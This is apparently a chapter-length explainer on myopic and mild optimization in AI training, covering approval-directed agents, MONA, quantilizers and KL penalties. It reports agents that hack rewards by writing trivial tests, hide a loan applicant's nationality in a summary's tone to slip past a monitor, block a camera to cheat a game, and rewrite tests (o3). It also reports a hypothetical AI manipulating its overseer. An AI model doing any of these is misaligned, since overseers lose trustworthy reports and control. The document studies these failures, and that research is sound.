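Christiano proposed this design in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent. It involves a person, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. For every available action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after thinking it over at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a* = argmaxₐ E[Hugh's rating of a]

This formula scores the action itself, whereas the older formula for a* scored outcomes. Foresight comes in only through Hugh, who rates an action highly if he expects it to turn out well. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when a better move exists that Hugh would not understand. Arthur's decisions are therefore only as good as the judgement of the weaker player.

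Christiano accepted this limit because mistakes would do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and someone soon notices. But an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design, so early mistakes don't have to be permanent.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur can cross a river by a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, or take a slightly longer road. Arthur doesn't know whether the bridge is sound but thinks Hugh does. If Hugh gives 1 to the best option and 0 to the other, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the road 0.01, so Arthur takes the bridge. If Hugh instead gives the road 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because the delay hardly matters, the road's expected rating is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.995, and Arthur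 takes the road.

One reader objected that a computer able to check every possible action would find a series of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. A defender replied that this is a problem only for a system that submits whole series of actions for approval, but agreed that a wide enough search will also find single actions that Hugh misjudges. Hugh therefore has to be smarter than the process that generates the actions.

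### Where the foresight goes

Short-sightedness can describe how developers train a system or how the system thinks. Myopic training reinforces each step only for its immediate score. A system that thinks myopically does not choose actions for their long-term consequences. Arthur thinks myopically by definition, but developers of neural networks can only choose the training and hope that it produces myopic thinking.

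In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that this need not follow. Ordinary RL values an action by its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a move that earns nothing now but leads to a position worth 10 is worth 9. An overseer who wants good play from a myopic learner also has to give that move about 9 points of approval. To predict that approval, the learner must work out where the move leads, which is the same thinking that ordinary RL encourages.

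The translation also works in reverse. For any approval function M, ordinary RL would teach the same behaviour if the reward for going from situation s to situation s′ by action a were

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

In the example this comes to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is what the move really earned.

Myopic training thus relies on the overseer's foresight instead of the learner's, and Ngo thought this would recreate the same incentives. He imagined a myopic AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts how the book will continue. The propaganda in that prediction persuades the overseer, who therefore approves of the first paragraph slightly more, and this reinforces the AI's habit of planning manipulation. Ngo thought an overseer whose predictions were too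 vague for this to happen would also be unable to teach difficult skills. For example, an overseer who cannot foresee which bolts a rocket needs cannot reward an AI for making them months ahead.

He also doubted that the design could be competitive, meaning able to perform as well as less safe designs. The developers of AlphaGo only had to tell it who had won each Go game. Myopic training would have required them to understand the advantages of each move, which Ngo guessed would have delayed the program by years or decades. An ordinary learner that sends an email can get its reward when the reply arrives, but a myopic one needs the email evaluated as soon as it is sent.

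The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. He argued for it because small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behavior score well, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI learned to drive in circles to collect points, and a person watching would not have approved of the moves that kept it circling. Ngo answered that an overseer who wants berries and approves whatever leads to them will also approve of gaining power to collect more. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the AI try to take over the world for berries.

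Each of them is right about a different kind of error. Suppose a fault in the scoring gives 100 points for reaching a worthless situation. With γ = 0.99, an ordinary RL agent 50 steps away values the route there at 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 61 points, so training draws it there even if nobody knows about the fault. A myopic learner gets nothing for those 50 steps unless the overseer approves of them. But if the overseer wrongly believes the situation is wonderful, every step towards it earns approval, as Ngo said. Myopic training therefore protects against faults the overseer has not noticed, but not against the overseer's own mistaken beliefs, including any that the AI has encouraged.

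### No guarantee of a short-sighted mind

*Open Problems with Myopia*, from 2021, examines how a myopic agent's reasoning could go wrong. In its main example, an agent that presses a button gains 1 point in the current episode but loses 10 points in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press the button. Holding back means giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptively aligned agent does.

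Yet an agent that cares only about the current episode might still not press the button. It could reason that its predecessor in the last episode thought exactly as it does, so if it presses, the predecessor probably pressed too. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none do, each gets 0. Not pressing then looks better by 9 points, although the agent's choice cannot change what its predecessor did. In another version, pressing loses the agent 10 points in every episode after the thousandth, and the agent does not know which episode it is in. If it thinks the chance of being past the thousandth is above 10%, it expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain. A short-sighted agent could also simply have the goal of not pressing the button.

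The proposed remedy was a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that never reasons in these ways. One commenter thought that current RL methods already reinforce most of the desired choices, if developers include suitable situations in training, but do little to shape how an agent reasons about where it is. These examples show that myopic training cannot guarantee a short-sighted agent. How often it fails is an empirical question. The examples also apply only to an agent that already reasons about copies of itself.

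### Long tasks

Some critics doubted that a short-sighted, or myopic, AI could do long tasks. They argued that if a plan brings about distant effects that someone chose in advance, something must have reasoned about those effects. In a 2021 exchange with Hubinger, critics who shared Yudkowsky's outlook concluded that a myopic AI would either be too weak for important work or copy a process that does the dangerous reasoning. Hubinger answered that such an AI can reason about the distant future when its present output requires it. In his view, it is myopic because its goals don't extend beyond that output, so it gains nothing by deceiving anyone. A critic pointed out that an exact copy of a deceptive planner would also deceive people. Hubinger agreed and said that developers must choose something honest to copy.

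Part of this objection no longer holds. Pretraining scores a language model one token at a time, yet the model writes coherent pages because the people who wrote its data planned ahead. It is less clear whether learning from human planning also works for tasks that no person has done.

### What pretraining changed

Next-token prediction is close to myopic training, since each prediction is scored separately. Errors on later words also adjust the network's calculations at earlier ones, so it can learn to compute information early that helps with later predictions. But training never rewards the network for steering the text, because the text is fixed in advance.

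RLHF on single replies closely resembles Christiano's proposal. A rater scores each reply after reading it, and nothing the user does later changes the score. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that people often introduce RLHF as a one-step problem, with the whole reply as a single action. Most of the training behind the first chatbots was therefore myopic or nearly so. Ngo's worry about competitiveness applied less to these systems because they learned skills by predicting human text, without an overseer having to teach those skills step by step.

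RL on long tasks reverses this. In the arrangement that *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes, an agent receives a single reward at the end, and training maximizes

J = E[R(τ)]

where τ is the whole record of commands and results, and R is the final reward. An early command therefore gets credit for everything that follows from it. With so little feedback, it is hard to tell which steps deserved the credit, so developers often add scores for intermediate steps, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains. The training is still far-sighted if later rewards also count towards earlier steps. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that reward hacking may get worse in long tasks, because a model can exploit the score through a series of actions instead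 of one shortcut, but leaves this for future work.

### MONA

A Google DeepMind team that included Shah turned the idea of approval into a training method for such agents. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one bad action scores well, from multi-step reward hacking, where at least two steps have to work together. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking even when nobody can detect it.

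In ordinary RL, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximizes the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the task. Under MONA, it learns to maximize

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the outcome. In the second formula, rᴬ replaces all of the later rewards in the first.

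In one of the MONA test settings, a language model receives a programming problem in plain English and first writes ten test cases for it. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the problem. The first model then writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. A test-quality score counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

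Suppose the agent must sort a list of numbers, and its programs still contain mistakes, so they pass eight out of ten varied tests. If we ignore the length penalty and set γ to 1, the agent earns 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 by writing varied tests and then a program that tries to sort. It could instead write the same test ten times, checking only that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 comes out unchanged. This test is valid and correct, and a program that returns its input passes it every time, so the agent earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary RL credits the extra 0.2 to both steps and so reinforces the trivial tests. It would do so even if the agent were a perfect programmer, because the sorting command adds eight characters, which increases the length penalty by 0.016.

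Under MONA, the step of writing tests earns 0.1 whether the tests are trivial or varied. Trivial tests make the next step easier, but the first step gets no credit for that, so training does not favour them, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick. When the agent then faces varied tests, it can score well only by writing a program that sorts.

The real agents behaved this way. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was submitting ten copies of the sorted list and a program that returned its input, while the MONA agent wrote a program that actually sorted. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten random seeds, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1,149 problems. Ordinary RL scored higher on the agents' own tests but lower than MONA on good-quality hidden tests. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them. The model already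 programmed well, so the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected training in subtle ways.

### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second setting, a language model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the right decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, so nationality predicts it perfectly, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality in the summary. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

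The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary RL agent scored well above that, but the monitor almost never objected to its summaries. The RL agent had learned to describe the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to infer the decision from that tone. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the RL agent's performance collapsed, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

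In one run the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model's earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality, so it never tried doing so openly. Developers can therefore get hidden reasoning even if they don't penalize open reasoning.

The language models in these experiments took only two steps per task. To test longer tasks, the team used a simple game on a four-by-four grid, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01, so even a full game of 50 moves loses only 0.5. An agent can therefore score more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first. Agents that optimized over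 many moves learned to do this, and MONA agents did not. In a version with neural networks, the ordinary agents ended up cheating in 91.5% of games. The MONA agents ended up cheating in none and pushed in a single box in 99.9%. MONA also stopped the cheating in agents that had started out cheating every time, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

The game also allows intermediate horizons. Agents that looked further ahead performed better when the approval was poor, but they cheated more. When cheating took more moves, agents could look further ahead before they started to cheat. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps its worst hack needs, so they would have to err toward a short horizon.

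### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the team replaced the rater with a frozen copy of the model, which read each summary and made a decision. The score of that decision became the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy could infer the applicant's nationality, and the reward hacking came back. The optimization was still myopic, but the approval now reflected which summaries led to high-scoring decisions.

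Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible methods by how much they depend on outcomes. One of the safest is to have an overseer personally judge how useful an action will be. It is riskier to delegate the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly forecast a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. Simulating the outcome is riskier still. If the overseer waits for the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary RL.

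This confirms much of what Ngo wrote in 2020. An overseer who can forecast the effects of a manipulation will reward it. Shah's reply holds for overseers who approve only what they understand, but they cannot teach strategies they don't understand.

Human overseers are too slow to rate every step of a large training run, so in practice a network would have to learn to predict their approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a first attempt at this in the grid game. Heath confirmed the 91.5% and 0% figures from the original team's released data, without repeating the full training. He then trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did what was intended in only 11.9% of games.

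The result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced either competence or cheating. The design also loses part of MONA's appeal, because a classifier can learn to predict cheating only if the cheats in its training examples are labeled.

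### The price of short-sightedness

Farquhar and colleagues answer the claim that a short-sighted system cannot do long tasks. They prove that if the approval equals the true future value of each action, MONA finds the best possible behaviour. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It often does better, and so can outperform pure imitation, because it can pick an action that the expert would not have picked.

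The claim that it will do worse than a system trained on outcomes still stands, but we can now describe the loss more precisely. MONA gives up whatever reward comes from strategies that the overseer would not approve in advance. Some of these strategies are brilliant, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to experts during a 2016 match and helped to win the game, while others are reward hacks. In Go, the score is exactly what people want, so giving up such strategies would only reduce useful performance. In the loan setting, all of the reward above 0.4 came from hidden discrimination, so MONA lost nothing that anyone wanted. How much useful performance is lost on a real task depends on how much of the extra reward comes from each kind of strategy. The loss is greatest in the research that people most want from advanced AI, where nobody knows the good strategies beforehand.

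MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that just lists the expected answer to each test. It also does not stop an agent from pursuing long-term aims it acquired in some other way. And a rater may approve of each step on a path that ends badly.

When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah presented MONA in a blog post, a commenter asked why companies were not already using it to train agents that operate computers. Shah replied that laboratories do not adopt every good idea, and that there was still little serious reward hacking for MONA to prevent. METR's findings on o3 later in 2025 weaken the second reason, but they do not show that MONA would have helped. Much of o3's cheating took place within a single program, and MONA prevents a hack only if developers divide the work into steps small enough to separate the parts of the hack.

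To settle the matter, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on tasks that take hundreds of steps and were not chosen for being easy to hack. Both copies would get identical feedback at each step, but only one would have later rewards passed back to earlier steps. The researchers would then compare the copies on a careful measure of quality that was not used in training. If MONA kept up as the tasks got longer, that would answer the competitiveness objection in practice. If it fell further behind, and close inspection showed that ordinary RL's lead came from doing the tasks better rather than hacking the reward, the loss in performance would probably be too large for most developers to accept. If ordinary RL won on the training score but lost on real quality, as it did in the programming test, developers would have a commercial reason to use MONA.

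The same experiment could test Ngo's objection about incentives. Researchers would repeat the MONA runs with approval from increasingly strong predictors, and record how strong the predictor is when performance catches up with ordinary RL and when multi-step hacking returns. If hacking always returned first, MONA could not match ordinary RL's performance while still preventing multi-step hacking.

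## AI that optimizes only mildly: from quantilizers to the KL penalty

MONA limits how far ahead training teaches an AI to look. Another approach, which researchers call mild optimization, limits how hard the AI searches for a high score. The Outcome Pump would throw the mother out of the building only if its weights rose very steeply with her distance from it. If nobody can write a score that leaves nothing out, an AI that settles for a fairly good score might avoid the extremes where omissions do the most damage.

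The most obvious mild optimizer is an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough, but a minimum standard does not rule out extreme plans. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink and may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The AI could choose a modest plan, but it could also choose one that consumes a galaxy to reach 99.999999%. It could even replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would easily pass the 95% mark.

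### Taylor's quantilizer

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an AI that chooses at random among fairly good actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer needs a score U, a fraction q, and a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draws one of them in proportion to its base probability. It imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution allows as q approaches 0.

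The safety guarantee takes two lines. Dropping the other actions divides the probability of each remaining action by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. If a person doing the task has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why the score overlooks the harm.

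Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. If an adversary can make any action as harmful as they like, as long as the expected harm under the base distribution stays within a fixed limit, they will put all the harm on the action whose probability the AI has raised by the largest factor. The worst case therefore depends only on that factor. If the factor can't exceed 1/q, the AI gets the highest expected score by multiplying the probabilities of the best actions by 1/q and never taking the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

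The guarantee also requires a limit on benefits that the score leaves out. Without one, rare wonderful actions could offset terrible ones in the base distribution's average, and the quantilizer might keep only the terrible ones. Carey (2019) proved in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that in that case, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Carey also tried quantilizers in three simple games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but earned points for leaning forward. An ordinary RL agent leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of 3,835 human demonstrations did much better than the RL agent, and also beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilizers beat the RL agent but did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of these two,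 a pinball game, was the only game where the guarantee applied. The games are therefore better evidence that quantilizers avoid exploits than that they improve on imitation.

### The old objections

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asked where a trusted base distribution would come from. Nobody at the time had a good model of what people would do given an open-ended task. The paper also warned that lowering q is tempting because it seems to improve performance, but that the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

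Another objection is that quantilizing gives weaker protection when the AI makes many choices in a row. Suppose an AI quantilizes each of 20 steps with q = 0.5. Each step at most doubles the probability of an action, but a sequence of 20 actions can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A disastrous sequence that a person would carry out once in a million attempts could become almost certain. The AI could avoid this by drawing whole plans instead of single steps, but then it needs a base distribution over whole plans.

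The third objection was that a mild agent may build a stronger one. A quantilizer resists this better than an AI that accepts any good enough plan. If the chance of building a maximizer is one in a million under the base distribution, it is at most one in 10,000 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. This partly answers the objection, but *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents. The answer also depends on a low base rate. Arbital remarks that a clever enough person might get lazy and build an AI to do the work. An engineer with a hard problem in 2026 may well start an RL training run, so building optimizers is no longer rare in the base distribution of an AI that copies engineers.

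### Language models as the base distribution

Language models supplied the base distribution that the quantilizer lacked. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how to build a quantilizer from a model trained on human text. The user prompts the model to write as a good person trying to accomplish some task, samples many answers, and keeps one of the best. In the discussion of *explained simply quantilizers*, one participant thought that a base model would make a quantilizer easy to build, but expected it to perform too poorly for practical use.

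The question has changed from whether a base distribution exists to whether it can be trusted. One reason for doubt is the prompt. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey observed that GPT-3 can be considered a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. If people would write a prompt once in a billion texts, a harmful continuation can be up to a billion times as likely after that prompt as in text generally, which makes the guarantee relative to ordinary human writing almost worthless.

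*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also doubts that the method's gains justify the computation. With q = 0.01, an AI needs about 100 samples to find one good enough, and gains only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of selection. Each further bit doubles the number of samples and weakens the guarantee by the same factor. One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from. That is a fair defence, but quantilizers still have to compete with methods that gain much more performance per unit of computation.

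### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, a common technique, comes close to quantilization. A computer draws n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an answer only if the model produces it at least once in n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's probability in a single draw. The expected harm is therefore at most n times that of a single draw. With n = 100, a risk of one in a million per draw again becomes at most one in 10,000.

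To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new model π has moved from a base model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the divergence for best-of-n is close to ln n − (n − 1)/n when the model has far more than n possible outputs. For n = 100, this is about 3.6 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the analysis to measures that give more weight to the largest increases in probability. The strictest of these never exceeds ln n, which is equivalent to saying that best-of-n makes no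 output more than n times as likely.

### What the KL penalty limits

Best-of-n is expensive because every answer requires n samples. Developers more often use RL to change the model itself, and add a KL penalty to keep it near the base model. Training then aims to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty matters even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text and never writes anything else. With it, the optimum is

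π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The formula resembles a gentler quantilizer but gives a different guarantee. A quantilizer never raises a probability by more than a factor of 1/q, whereas exp(r/β) grows exponentially with the reward. If β = 1 and the reward model wrongly gives one of two equally good answers 10 extra points, that answer's probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 caps the increase at exp(1/β), but with β = 0.05 the cap is about 485 million.

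The penalty limits only the average departure from the base model. To produce a one-in-a-million output every time, a model needs a divergence of

ln(1 / 10⁻⁶) ≈ 13.8 nats

Over a 1,000-token answer, this averages less than 0.014 nats per token, which is easy to miss. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of about 4.6 nats and gives the same output at most once in 10,000 tries. Another model with the same divergence could give it 38% of the time if it left the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. The same KL limit therefore allows a slight change everywhere or a huge change in one place.

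How well a KL penalty works depends partly on how the reward goes wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. They proved that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the base model and being no more useful. It only has to make the huge errors slightly more common. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty instead leads to ever better results.

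Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, and the evidence mostly pointed to light tails. They searched for a text that one of the models would greatly overrate. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the penalty would have outweighed the gain. They concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works, and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

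### A good predictor makes a poor brake

The penalty completely rules out any output to which the base model gives zero probability, because giving that output any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. But language models give almost no outputs zero probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that they usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

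Cohen and Hutter, who defended imitation as probably safe, think this makes an imitator unreliable for restraining RL. Their 2025 paper with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, considers a base model that is an ideal Bayesian predictor trained on the actions of trusted people. Training makes KL(people ‖ base) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ base) small, but neither limits KL(agent ‖ people). Suppose people never delete the backups, but the predictor gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand because its training data can't rule it out. An agent that deletes them at that rate matches the base model exactly and incurs no penalty, yet its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

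The main argument concerns new situations and has four steps:

1. In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful predictor cannot rule out actions that the people would in fact never take.
2. An RL agent can find those actions and make them common.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "do whatever maximizes this number".
4. A predictor that favours simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

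Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For every hypothesis about how people act, there is a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, such as the first message dated 2031, and then predicts that people will maximize the reward. Both fit the data so far equally well. The predictor therefore gives the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward, the search for a high-scoring strategy and one further technical quantity.

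An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes its reward incurs a KL penalty of at most about Δ bits. If Δ were 40, the penalty would total about 28 nats over the rest of the agent's life. Most of it comes at the start, because the predictor treats the agent's actions as further evidence about people. After a few strange actions, it begins to predict more of them, so continuing adds little to the penalty.

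Training the predictor on more data barely helps. The bound depends on training time only because the simplest event that has not yet happened gets harder to describe as time passes, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers who want safety would therefore need a tight limit on KL over the agent's whole lifetime, and could hardly relax it as their base models improved.

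The theorem assumes a predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis, which no real computer can do. It shows that a strategy with nearly maximal reward and a small KL penalty exists, not that training will find it. To conclude that a catastrophe would follow, one must also assume that nearly maximal reward requires something terrible, such as seizing control of the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to work out how to do it. Cohen and colleagues state these conditions and say that systems at the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

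### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the failure in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The base model played a student in a conversation, and an RL agent built on the same model played the teacher. For each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply's tone was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

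With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more replies. With 10 nats, it moved in the same direction with moderate success.

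With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 in the training data would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was closer to the base model's imitation of people than to how people actually behave. GPT-3.5, as judge, chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

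When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the total KL budget the same, the share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. A lower average KL per token therefore gave no extra protection, so developers should monitor the total KL.

The experiment supports steps 2 and 4 better than step 3. Silence was a simple behaviour that happened to earn a high reward, but maximizing the reward was not what made it simple. The study also used only one base model, so it could not show whether the problem grows with capability.

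### Asking for help instead

The proposed alternative uses a pessimistic imitator as the base model. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what people would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis assigns 70% to waiting, 30% to sending an email and 0% to deleting a file, while another assigns 50%, 30% and 20%. The imitator gives these actions 50%, 30% and 0%, and asks a person for help with the remaining 20% probability.

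If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Under such a limit, the agent cannot do anything the people would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

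Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. A collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis. The agent would also have to stop and ask, though the theory implies that it would do so less and less often. One critic made the more basic objection that people often want results they would not know how to achieve. A person can recognize that malaria is gone even if they were unlikely to take any of the steps that cured it. Any limit based on what people might do rules out some of those results, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their proposal would limit superhuman performance.

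### Learned rewards under pressure

Over-optimization occurs when a model's score keeps rising after its real quality has begun to fall. The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. As the language models' KL divergence from the original model increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score in about the same way as stopping training early. Larger language models over-optimized by similar amounts at the same KL divergence, so this experiment provides no evidence that capability alone makes the problem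 worse.

Two papers from 2026 describe the trade-off more exactly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL. In its tests, best-of-n came close to this limit, while two common RL algorithms fell well short. The paper also proves that the loss from using a flawed reward increases with the reward's error and as the penalty weakens, and that averaging several reward models reduces this loss. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a law that relates performance to optimization effort and to the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law closely fitted the results for both best-of-n and KL-penalized optimization.

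Better reward models have not eliminated over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys evidence that reward models which reason before scoring do better on test sets, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a model trains against them. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less.

Best-of-n is vulnerable too, since its bound covers rare disasters but not ordinary answers that merely look good. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the score of any answer that is unusual for the base model, because reward models tend to be reliable only on typical answers. This resembles the pessimistic imitator, except that the caution is built into the score.

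### Developers drop the penalty

The KL penalty remains standard where the reward is a learned model of human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says RLHF typically includes it to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward. Papers on RL for checkable tasks, such as mathematics, often still write the penalty into the formula (for example, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective*, 2026).

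Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for such tasks. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that the makers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the published method for Kimi K3 has no penalty and no reference model. Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward of an agent that works in a computer terminal, so the team set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Developers of agents still limit how far the model moves between generating its training data and learning from it. This keeps training stable but doesn't tie the model to the base distribution.

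Lambert's justification is that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned ones. That is true of rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, but it is less reassuring for programming agents, since o3 rewrote the tests that were supposed to check its work.

Lambert also cites evidence that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty, because it learns from the model's own outputs. In one comparison, an RL-trained model kept its old abilities much better than one trained on fixed examples. But this tendency doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the model moves, and a KL divergence of 13.8 nats is very close by most standards.

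### How the objection could return

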